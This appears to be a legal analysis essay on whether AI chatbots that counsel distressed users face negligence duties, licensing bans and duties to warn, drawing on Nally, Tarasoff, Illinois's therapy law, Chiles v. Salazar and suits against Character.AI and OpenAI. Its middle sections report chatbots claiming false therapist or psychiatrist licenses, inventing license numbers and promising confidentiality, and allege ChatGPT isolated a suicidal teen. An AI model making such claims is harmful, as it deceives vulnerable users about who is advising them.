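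Kaufman proposed a small duty. A counselor who has taken on a long relationship with someone they perceive as suicidal must recognize the limits of their own competence and advise the person to seek medical care. In most cases, the counselor would not have to break a confidence. Kaufman found that the pastors had done enough to meet this duty, and so agreed that they should win. The same duty would suit Ruth's assistant well, and the assistant plainly failed to meet it in the kind transcript.

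These opinions offer less support for a duty to someone who writes only once, in a crisis, so an exception for acute danger would need some other basis. The Court of Appeal had exempted services such as teen hotlines, which it thought offered only "band aid counseling". Kaufman agreed that hotlines had no "meaningful resemblance" to the relationship between Nally and his pastors.

*Nally* gives a provider little protection against claims over harmful replies. The parents also alleged that the pastors had recklessly encouraged their son's suicide, but that claim failed for lack of evidence. The parents had no record of what Thomson told their son in private, so they offered a tape of a class Thomson taught after the death, which the trial judge excluded. Ruth's family could ask for the full transcript, and if it contained replies that increased her danger, they could rely on the ordinary duty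 of care.

Later courts followed California in rejecting clergy malpractice claims. Church Law & Tax's reference *Pastor, Church & Law* calls *Nally* the most significant ruling on clergy malpractice, and decisions such as *Dausch v. Rykse* list it among the state cases rejecting the claim. Many of the reasons for not holding ministers to a clinician's duties are religious, so these cases are a weak guide to how courts would treat software. A provider sued in California would still cite *Nally*, because the majority's conclusion covers counseling on "secular or spiritual matters".

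### The counselor and the barn

Three years earlier, the Vermont Supreme Court had reached a very different result in *Peck v. Counseling Service of Addison County, Inc* (1985), a case about danger to other people. John Peck, a 29-year-old outpatient at a mental health agency, argued with his father and then told his therapist that he wanted to get back at him. When she asked how, he said, "I don't know, I could burn down his barn." She talked through the consequences with him and got him to promise not to do it. She believed him and told nobody. The next night he burned the barn down, and his parents sued the agency.

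*Standard of Care, Duty, and Causation in Failure to Warn Actions* (1986), a note in the *Vermont Law Review*, reports that the therapist was a counselor with a master's degree in education and that Vermont did not require counselors to have a license. The court nevertheless held her to the standards of the mental health profession and extended to her the duty that California's *Tarasoff* decision had placed on psychotherapists. The agency argued that it had no control over an outpatient, but the court replied that the therapist-patient relationship was enough to create the duty, even without the kind of control a hospital has.

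Good faith did not protect the agency from liability either. The trial judge had found the therapist negligent because she trusted John's promise without enough information, including his latest medical history. The agency had no system for sharing records with his outside doctors, and no written policy on when its staff should consult each other about a dangerous patient. Ruth's lawyers could look for similar gaps at the provider, such as a filter that might have flagged her messages without changing how the assistant replied.

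The law review note criticizes the court for applying one undefined standard to everyone from psychiatrists to counselors. A psychiatrist may foresee a danger that a counselor would miss, so the note proposes holding each professional to the standard of their own specialty. Justice Billings dissented because the counselor honestly believed there was no threat. But the Vermont General Assembly later wrote the court's rule into a statute, while overturning a 2016 decision that it thought had gone too far.

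*Peck* is good authority that a missing license does not excuse a counselor. It is weaker authority for the functional-role standard, because the agency openly offered mental health treatment and its therapist met a statutory definition that required training and demonstrated competence. Her work matched how she was presented, so the case did not test whether the work alone would create a duty. The New York chiropractor had also claimed to be able to treat disease. Of the courts in these three disputes, only the California Court of Appeal based a duty on counseling alone, and the high court overruled it within fifteen months.

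### Does offering crisis help create a duty?

The law of undertakings may help Ruth even if a court doesn't find that the assistant was her counselor. Section 42 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts covers a person who undertakes a service for someone and knows, or should know, that the service reduces that person's risk of physical harm. The helper must then use reasonable care if carelessness would leave the person in more danger than no help would, or if anyone relies on the helper to be careful. California courts apply a similar rule, as in *Scott v. C.R. Bard* (2014), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts.

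Section 43 extends the idea to third parties. It adds one further ground, which applies when the helper has taken over a duty that the recipient of the service owed to someone else. *Torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014), a post on a blog about Vermont decisions, quotes the section. If a college owed its students a duty of protection and replaced its counseling staff with an assistant, the assistant's provider might fall under this rule. Bittakis (2015) observes that the section focuses on how the defendant's conduct affects the person at risk.

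A helper can undertake a service without promising anything. An opinion in the Minnesota case *Bjerke v. Johnson* reports finding no decision that required an explicit promise, and cites a security company that, by patrolling a garage, took on the operator's duty to protect customers. A provider could similarly undertake to protect users through what its product does, even if its terms of service promise nothing.

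Detecting distress is probably not enough to create a duty of care. Suppose a filter marks Ruth's message as a possible sign of suicidal thinking, and nothing else happens. She has received no service, she is in no more danger than before, and she cannot rely on a filter she has never heard of. That could change if the company had told the public that it watches for such signs and responds to them. Ruth or her sister might then rely on the system. Her sister, for example, might decide not to call because she assumed someone would notice.

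Offering crisis help is much closer to an undertaking. If the assistant asks Ruth whether she is safe, helps her plan how to get through the night and tells her to come back whenever the thoughts return, it is providing a service meant to reduce her risk. A provider that trained the model to respond this way could hardly claim not to know that purpose. Her lawyers would then have to prove either that she relied on the help or that it increased her danger. Two months of confiding in nobody else is fair evidence of reliance. Increased danger is harder to prove, because a court would compare her position with what it would have been without the help, and she might have told nobody anyway.

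How far the duty extends depends on what the helper took on. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew a similar limit in a case about pumps at a depot. It decided that the pump company had not taken over the depot's duty to train its workers, because that requires "a specific undertaking, not just general services". An assistant that gives Ruth a crisis number should give one that works, but it has not agreed to check on her in the morning unless it told her it would. The duty also requires only reasonable care. To hold the assistant to a counselor's standard of skill, her lawyers would have to go back to section 299A and argue that making a safety plan with a suicidal person is a professional service.

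If a company takes on duties once it begins to help, it has a reason not to begin. A provider that never asked Ruth whether she was safe would have undertaken less than one that asked and handled the answer badly. Courts can reduce this incentive by limiting the duty to the help offered, but they cannot use the undertaking rules to require help from a provider that has offered none.

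## Does licensing law look at what a chatbot does or at what it claims to be?

Licensing law covers both what a chatbot does and what it claims to be, sometimes in a single statute. Unlicensed practice includes doing work that a state reserves for license holders and claiming to be authorized to do it. Lawyers call such a claim "holding out." Ruth's assistant has done much of a counselor's work but has not told her that it holds a license. The assistant's provider therefore faces more legal risk from a rule about the work than from a rule about the claim.

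States can enforce these laws before anyone gets hurt. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, for example, a court can stop an unlicensed practitioner without proof that anyone was injured. The state therefore doesn't have to prove causation, which Ruth's family would have difficulty proving in a negligence suit. But the usual remedies are a fine or an order to stop, and neither would compensate Ruth.

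### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025, and its statement of purpose mentions "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Its central clause bars any person or company from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the clause covers both providing and advertising, a company can break the law through what its service does or what it claims about the service.

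The Act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. This definition does not depend on the provider's title or claims, so calling a product a wellness companion would not exempt it if it treated people for depression.

For a general-purpose assistant, much depends on whether a court reads the word "to" as referring to the company's reason for offering the service or to the purpose of a particular exchange. On the first reading, the provider has a good argument, because it offers a tool for almost any task and Ruth chose to discuss her marriage with it. On the second, its argument is weaker, because the only point of the breathing exercise the assistant suggested was to make Ruth feel better. The company's training records could also be evidence that it meant such replies to help.

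A court would need to put some limit on "improve", or the Act would cover yoga teachers. It could look to the Act's definition of "therapeutic communication", whose examples include reflecting a client's thoughts and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. Those examples describe Ruth's evenings fairly well. But the definition covers only interactions "in a clinical or professional setting", and the Act applies it to what licensed professionals do with AI, not to the general ban. The state could cite the examples as evidence of what legislators regarded as therapy. The provider would reply that legislators could have used the same words in the ban if they had wanted it to cover software that offers sympathy.

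### An exemption that depends on a claim

The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that are publicly available and "do not purport to offer therapy". Peer support must come from people who have lived with mental illness or recovered from substance use, so an assistant cannot qualify. Religious counseling must come from religious leaders, be explicitly faith-based, and not be presented as clinical. The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Nally*, leaving open whether unlicensed counselors might be liable if they hold themselves out as professionals.

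A provider would rely on the self-help exemption, but it would first have to persuade a court that a conversation counts as "materials" or "resources". A workbook on depression has the same text for every reader, while the assistant based its replies to Ruth on what she had told it the week before. But a website that picks exercises based on a visitor's answers still looks like self-help, and a court could see an assistant as an elaborate version of such a site.

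The provider would also have to show that the service did not purport to offer therapy. The Act does not specify whether this depends on the company's terms or on what the assistant tells users. If the assistant had told Ruth to think of it as her therapist, the exemption might not apply, even though the terms of service describe it as a general tool.

Illinois therefore looks first at what a service does, then exempts some services based on what they claim to be. A company that sells an AI therapist breaks the law, but a general-purpose assistant that answers an occasional question about anxiety probably does not. If that assistant counseled someone every night for two months, the text of the law could support either result.

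### Why a ban is different from a duty of care

If the Act does cover Ruth's assistant, the provider cannot comply by improving it, because only a licensed individual may conduct therapy and software cannot become one. An assistant that asked Ruth about suicide, urged her to see a doctor and returned to the subject the next night would be acting as a careful counselor does, but it would also look more like an unlicensed therapist. A functional-role standard therefore encourages a company to improve its assistant's counseling when the standard is part of tort law, and to stop the counseling altogether when it is part of a ban. Such a ban would deliberately drive helpers away, an effect Chief Justice Lucas worried about in *Nally*.

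That may be the right policy if the counseling does more harm than good, but it is a poor one for a user like Ruth if she would otherwise talk to nobody.

The rules for licensed professionals are also strict. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and remains fully responsible for what it produces. But the therapist may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the last phrase could stop a clinic from using software to flag a client's suicidal messages between appointments. The provider of a general-purpose assistant may run such a filter, even if it has no clinicians to respond to what the filter finds, because this rule binds only license holders.

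A therapist who records or transcribes a session also needs the client's consent before using AI on the recording. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent. Ruth's click two months ago would not count as consent under this rule, although the rule does not apply to her provider.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If the department counted each of Ruth's sixty nights separately, the maximum would be $600,000 for her alone, and the total would grow with each similar user. Counting the whole service as one violation would limit the penalty to $10,000, a trivial amount for a large company.

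The Act has no provision allowing users to sue. A penalty might not help Ruth's lawyers much in a negligence case either, at least in a court that followed *Brown v. Shyne*, where the New York Court of Appeals held that lacking a license was not evidence of carelessness.

### What other states turn on

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such laws differ greatly, although the title describes them all as bans.

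Nevada's AB 406 uses both standards. It restricts AI systems programmed to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it, and it forbids companies to represent that a system can provide such care. Because the first restriction depends on how a system is programmed, the provider of a general-purpose assistant could argue that it built the assistant for other purposes and that Ruth turned it into a counselor. Tennessee's SB 1580 depends on the claim. It forbids companies to advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one.

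California's AB 489 also regulates what a chatbot claims to be. It extends the state's restrictions on misleading professional titles to AI, covering both a company's advertising and the system's messages to users. An assistant would violate the law by implying that a licensed person was giving the advice, but not merely by giving bad advice.

Utah's HB 452 regulates "mental health chatbots" rather than banning them. The law covers a product if it holds conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, and if either its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The law therefore looks at both what a chatbot does and what it claims or appears to be, and a company can't avoid it just by labeling its product as something else. Suppliers also have an affirmative defense, which they must prove, if they adopt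 a written safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. Unlike Illinois's law, which gives companies a reason to withdraw, this defense gives them a reason to improve their products.

Ruth's assistant would comply with the law in Tennessee and California as long as it didn't claim to be a professional. In Nevada, whether it complied would depend on what the provider had programmed it to do, and in Utah, on what a reasonable user would believe it could do.

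### Chatbots that claim to have licenses

Most of the early complaints to regulators concerned chatbots presented as mental health providers. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups sent a complaint to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state, and to the Federal Trade Commission. *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) concerns Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users create characters for other people to talk to. One Character.AI character, described as a licensed therapist, had 46 million interactions.

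The groups tested the characters. A therapy character on Meta's service claimed to be licensed in the District of Columbia, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. The popular Character.AI therapist claimed two credentials but declined to give a license number, falsely saying that professional ethics forbade it. Characters on both services also promised confidentiality, although the companies' privacy policies allowed broad use of the conversations.

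In the most useful test, the groups made their own "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. When asked about its credentials, it replied that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave the number 5255. The state's social work board had no record of that license. The description matters because a company might otherwise blame the false credentials on the user who created the character.

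Who wrote the false statement also matters for Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the protection does not apply because the company's own model generated the statement. The test supports that argument well for this one character. The argument would be harder to make about a character whose creator had written "licensed therapist" into the description.

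The complaint cites ChatGPT as a contrast because it did not claim a license or promise confidentiality in the groups' test. This distinction makes sense in a complaint about deception, but a standard based on what a chatbot claims to be would do little for Ruth. A general-purpose assistant could meet the groups' main demands without changing how it counsels her.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general raised wider concerns about harmful chatbot replies in a letter to AI companies. The letter imposes no duty, but it makes it harder for those companies to claim later that they did not know of the problem.

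### Pennsylvania and "Emilie"

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, filed on May 1, 2026, accuses Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, of practicing medicine without a license. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called it the first such enforcement action announced by a governor, and said the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

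According to the petition, a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to hold British and Pennsylvania licenses, and it gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number.

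The Medical Practice Act forbids anyone who is not a medical doctor from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, using a doctor's title to appear authorized, or otherwise presenting themselves as authorized. Only the first of these four prohibitions is about the work itself. The state cites all four in its petition, but bases its argument on Emilie's title and false license number. It does not argue that a conversation about sadness and tiredness is medicine. If the state wins on this argument, the company could probably comply by stopping its characters from claiming licenses, and Emilie could continue to ask people about their depression.

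Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes a company spokesperson who declined to discuss the suit but described the characters as fictional and intended for entertainment. The spokesperson added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that the character is not a real person and that users should not rely on it for professional advice.

This defense has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like a prompt for role-play, and actors who play doctors aren't accused of practicing medicine. Many of the people behind those 45,500 interactions may have wanted a story. But the investigator asked a factual question about a license in his own state, and the system gave him a number that a worried user might well believe. The disclaimers also help the defense less if they resemble the one the Consumer Federation of America saw a year earlier on Character.AI's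 most popular therapist, which was in small type and visible only during the first few messages.

Here the company's claim conflicts with its character's claim. Pennsylvania treats the company as responsible for the character's claim, which makes sense because that is the one users see when deciding whether to trust the advice.

*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reports that, like Emilie, chatbots on five other sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when a journalist tested them. In some cases the journalist had first written the description that made the chatbot a doctor, so the tests are better evidence that the sites failed to block such claims than of how often users encounter them.

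The court may never decide the question. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with a $20 million offer from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but an exception for governments enforcing regulatory laws might let Pennsylvania continue its case. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

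The states have meanwhile sought much of what they want through the bankruptcy sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, filed two days after the bankruptcy began. The coalition wants any buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to add safeguards for users in crisis. The notice is not a formal objection to a sale, but the states reserved the right to file one later.

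### Empathy as unlicensed psychology

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, make a much bolder licensing argument against OpenAI. In paragraph 222 of their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that ChatGPT practiced psychology by using "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to change their son's feelings and behavior. They do not allege that it claimed to be a psychologist.

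The parents rely on section 2903 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bars the practice of psychology without a license. As the complaint quotes it, the section defines psychotherapy by what the practitioner does, broadly enough to include using psychological methods to help someone modify feelings, attitudes and behaviors that are "ineffectual or maladaptive". If a court accepted the parents' reading, Ruth's provider could have been practicing psychology since her first week, when the assistant began asking how long she had felt this way.

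The definition fits some of the parents' allegations better than others. They say that ChatGPT took on the role of a therapist, asked open-ended questions and encouraged Adam to explore his thoughts, but also that it pushed him deeper into maladaptive thinking and away from his family. OpenAI could argue that the statute covers helping people change harmful feelings, and that the complaint describes the opposite. But a practitioner who makes patients worse is still practicing, as the chiropractor in *Brown v. Shyne* was.

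A more serious difficulty is that the argument is too broad. Friends, teachers and bartenders also ask open-ended questions and respond with sympathy. The complaint relies on the word "clinical" in "clinical empathy" to distinguish the assistant from these people, but it gives no test for when empathy becomes clinical. The argument would be stronger if it relied on the whole pattern of the conversations, as the test with five signs does, instead of treating each sympathetic question as a sign of unlicensed practice.

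The parents bring this claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so they can base a private suit on a licensing statute. They also argue in paragraph 223 that OpenAI's conduct was unfair because it undermined the policy behind the licensing laws, along with a California rule that generally requires a parent's involvement in a minor's counseling. A judge could accept this second argument without deciding that software can practice psychology. An adult such as Ruth could not rely on the rule about minors.

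The licensing claim would bring the Raines little money. They seek damages under their other claims, and under this one they seek a refund of their son's subscription. They also want a court order that would change the product, including by making it automatically end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods. A human psychologist who ended the session whenever a patient mentioned self-harm would be acting very badly. The parents object that ChatGPT does a psychologist's work without a license, but their remedy would make it behave less like a good psychologist. Their position is consistent if software should not do this work at all, but it will not help someone who wants the assistant to meet a counselor's duties.

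### Is talk therapy protected speech?

Any rule based on what a chatbot does faces the objection that counseling is speech, which the First Amendment protects. That objection became much stronger on March 31, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* 8 to 1.

The Court had already refused to recognize a separate category of "professional speech" in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required certain crisis pregnancy centers to post notices informing low-income patients that the state paid for qualifying abortions. It argued that it was regulating professional speech, which deserved less protection than other speech. The Court rejected that argument, but it allowed states more room to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and to regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally restricts what people say. A rule that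 a surgeon must obtain informed consent counts as regulating conduct because it accompanies a physical procedure.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy. A 2019 state law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. Chiles challenged the law as it applied to her conversations with clients. Two lower courts refused to block it because they thought it regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally.

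The Supreme Court reversed in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that Chiles does nothing but speak, and that the state cannot turn her speech into conduct by calling it a treatment (edited opinion in Barnett and Blackman, 2026). He added that the law allowed counselors to express one view of sexuality and gender but not the other. Laws that discriminate between viewpoints almost always fail strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without applying that test, and they left alone the parts of the law that cover physical treatments.

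Gorsuch's method resembles the functional-role standard, except that he applied it to the state. He looked at what the counselor did, which was talk, and gave no weight to what Colorado called it. A provider that objects to the Illinois Act could argue that if talk therapy by a trained counselor is speech, so is a sympathetic reply from an assistant, and that Illinois cannot turn that reply into conduct by defining it as a "service".

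### What the decision means for rules based on function

Illinois could make three main replies. The first is that its Act favors no viewpoint, since an unlicensed company may not provide therapy whatever opinions its product expresses. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law of this kind would raise "a different and more difficult question", and that courts might examine it less strictly if there was no real sign that the state was suppressing ideas. But no other justice joined them, and the majority opinion treats any law that restricts speech because of its content as presumptively unconstitutional.

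The state could also argue that it is deciding who may practice, as licensing laws always have. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) supports this argument by contrasting Colorado's law with traditional licensing laws, which "addressed qualifications" and did not dictate a professional's point of view. The argument is weaker for Illinois because its Act lets a person qualify for a license but gives an AI system no way to do so. Even if a company's assistant outperformed every therapist in the state, the company would have to keep it from offering therapy. The Court also observed that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976, which a challenger could use to argue that licensing talk therapy has a much shorter history than licensing medicine.

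Finally, Illinois could argue that a chatbot's output is not anyone's protected speech. Chiles is a person with views of her own, while a provider does not choose each sentence its model produces. In the *Garcia* case against Character Technologies, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat such output as protected. If higher courts agree, *Chiles* will matter much less for software than for human counselors.

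The licensing argument in the *Raine* case is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than the Illinois Act, because it would make empathy and open-ended questions unlawful in themselves. The parents have other, stronger grounds, including California's law against deliberately encouraging someone to commit suicide. Gorsuch accepted that states can restrict speech closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, so a claim about encouragement does not depend on whether a court would call the conversation therapy.

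Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had endangered ordinary regulation of health care. She saw Chiles's words as a tool of treatment that the state could regulate like any other. In a passage quoted in CAFE's case brief, she warned that the decision might make speech-only therapies "effectively unregulatable" through licensing standards, malpractice liability or any other means. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) also reported new doubts about how far licensing boards can discipline harmful practices that involve speech. Kagan's opinion suggests that Jackson's fear may be exaggerated, but the Court has not said which rules for counselors' speech will survive.

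### What it means for false credentials and for duties of care

Laws against false credentials are easier to defend under the First Amendment. The majority in *Chiles* listed fraud among the traditional exceptions to strict scrutiny, and a made-up license number is a false statement of fact that a board can quickly check. Pennsylvania's suit does not depend on what Emilie says about depression or its treatment. A state could probably also require an assistant to disclose that it has no license, since that information is factual and hard to dispute. However, a court might doubt whether every message in a private conversation counts as commercial speech.

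The Constitution still protects some lies. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. A state is on safer legal ground when it targets lies that lead people to trust a product or pay for it. It also has to leave room for fiction. A novelist might ask an assistant to play her character's therapist and claim to be licensed, and a rule that punished every chatbot for saying "I am a psychiatrist" would interfere with her work. The state could avoid this by instead requiring a truthful answer when a user sincerely asks about credentials, although the assistant would sometimes have to guess whether the question was part of the story.

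*Chiles* also leaves more room for negligence suits than for bans. The Court rejected Colorado's comparison of its law to malpractice liability. According to the official summary, a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and this demanding requirement leaves "breathing room for protected speech". Colorado's law, by contrast, threatened a counselor's license for expressing a view, whether or not anyone was hurt. Having to prove causation therefore makes the suit by Ruth's family harder to win, but it also helps make the suit constitutional. Illinois can impose a penalty more easily because it needs no such proof, but that also makes the penalty easier to challenge.

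In the transcript where the assistant was kind but never mentioned a doctor, a duty to refer Ruth would have required the provider's product to say something, which raises the problem of compelled speech at issue in *NIFLA*. But advice to see a doctor or call a crisis line is far less controversial than a notice about abortion, and a jury that found the whole conversation careless would not be dictating particular words. A statute that prescribed a script for every user who mentioned despair would be easier to attack. The provider could argue that the state was writing its product's responses, and a clinician might add that a fixed script is a bad way to talk to someone like Ruth.

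## Must a chatbot company warn others about a dangerous user?

As of early December 2026, no American court is known to have required a chatbot company to warn anyone about a dangerous user. Most states require therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, a duty that grew out of a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California. Dozens of lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada now raise the question of whether a chatbot company has a similar duty.

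So far, Ruth has been the person at risk. Suppose that on the fiftieth night she writes that she is going to kill her husband when he returns from a trip. He has never used the assistant and has no agreement with the provider. Any duty to protect him would have to come from the assistant's role in Ruth's life or from what the provider knows about her.

### The death of Tatiana Tarasoff

The California Supreme Court took the facts in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) from the complaints of Tatiana Tarasoff's parents. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital, and Moore asked the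 campus police for help.

Officers picked Poddar up, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, had the copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and ordered that nobody try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her on October 27.

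A trial judge dismissed the parents' suit. Justice Tobriner, writing for four of the seven justices, revived part of it. He held that the therapists' special relationship with Poddar, the dangerous person, created a duty to protect Tarasoff, even though they had no relationship with her. He compared the therapists to doctors, whom courts had held liable to people who caught a contagious disease from a patient.

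Under his rule, therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by their profession's standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Moore had told the police, but the parents could still argue that someone should have warned their daughter.

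The court ruled, however, that the campus police owed Tarasoff no warning, even though they knew about the threat and had briefly detained Poddar, because they had no special relationship with either of them. This ruling is a serious obstacle to arguing that a provider must act simply because it knows about a threat.

### Confidences and false predictions

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional groups told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that therapists need only use the skill normal in their profession, and that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings.

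The therapists also argued that patients will not speak freely unless they trust that their words will stay private. Tobriner accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality, and that patients often voice threats they never carry out. He therefore allowed disclosure only when it is necessary to avert danger, and then only in the way that best preserves the patient's privacy. His best-known sentence is "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." State law already removed the courtroom privilege for a patient's confidences when disclosure was necessary to prevent a danger.

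Justice Mosk agreed that the suit could continue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would have dropped the words "should have" because he doubted that any professional standard for predicting violence existed. He wrote that holding therapists liable for failing to foresee violence would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, dissented in full. He thought the legislature had already chosen confidentiality over warnings. He also thought the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence" because some dangerous people would avoid treatment, others would hide what mattered most, and a warning would destroy the trust that therapy depends on. Clark expected therapists to commit more patients to hospitals to protect themselves from lawsuits. He cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many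 as twenty harmless people for each one who would become violent.

The majority called the harm to patients "uncertain and conjectural", but Clark's concern has some force in Ruth's case. People in failing marriages write furious things about their spouses. If she thought one such sentence could lead to a police visit, she might stop writing about her marriage, which she has told nobody else about.

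### How California narrowed the duty

The same court limited the duty four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighborhood but had not said which one. Within a day he killed a neighbor's son. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, other parents nearby or the offender's mother. The court found no duty to warn, because the offender had not threatened an identifiable victim and general warnings would have done little good.

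California's legislature went further in 1985 with section 43.92 of the Civil Code, under which a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The legislature accepted much of Mosk's objection to liability for failed predictions. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to Lior, a 2013 amendment changed the duty's name from "warn and protect" to "protect."

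States differ on whether therapists must act on a patient's threat. Lior counts 29 that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit but do not require a therapist to disclose a threat, and four that recognize neither rule. States also differ on which threats the duty covers. Vermont's high court applied it to a threat against a barn, while California's statute requires a threat of physical violence against a person.

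Section 43.92 applies to psychotherapists, a term that California law defines mainly by license. A provider that insists it is not a therapist would have trouble claiming the section's protection. A court that created a duty for providers would then have to set its own limits. Demanding more foresight from a software company than from a psychiatrist would be odd, so the court would probably borrow the section's requirement of a serious threat against an identifiable person. Ruth's message would meet that requirement. The provider might know her husband only by his first name, but it could give the police whatever account details it had.

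### The two-step test

Since 2021, California courts have decided questions like this in two steps. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the case about the abusive coach, Justice Kruger wrote that a court must first ask whether a special relationship, or "some other set of circumstances", creates a duty to protect. If so, the court then considers whether policy reasons justify limiting that duty. Those reasons, known as the Rowland factors after a 1968 case, include foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant.

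Lower courts had combined these two questions differently. Horvitz & Levy (2021), the law firm that represented USA Taekwondo, points out that the high court approved the appeals court's method without deciding whether the appeals court had applied it properly. *Brown* is therefore a better guide to the order of the questions than to how a court should answer them.

The order still makes a large difference. Tobriner called foreseeability the most important consideration in establishing a duty, and he left open whether it could be enough by itself when the danger came from another person. Under *Brown* it cannot, because foreseeability is one of the policy factors, and those can only limit a duty that has some other source. So a provider could foresee a shooting and still win at the first step.

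### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Dozens of other people were injured.

OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using the service. According to Lior, OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting law enforcement, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge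 orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The letter is not an admission that the law required a report, since a company can regret a lawful decision.

The families allege that OpenAI knew much more than this. Edelson PC (2026), the firm that filed seven of the suits in federal court in California in April, says an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". A specialized safety team allegedly reviewed the account, concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people, and urged the company's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account. The suits claim negligence, wrongful death, product liability, aiding and abetting, and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law.

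Later suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which the political strategist Chris Lehane leads, blocked the report (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, it would help the plaintiffs on moral blame, one of the Rowland factors, because a public relations team has no expertise in judging whether someone is dangerous.

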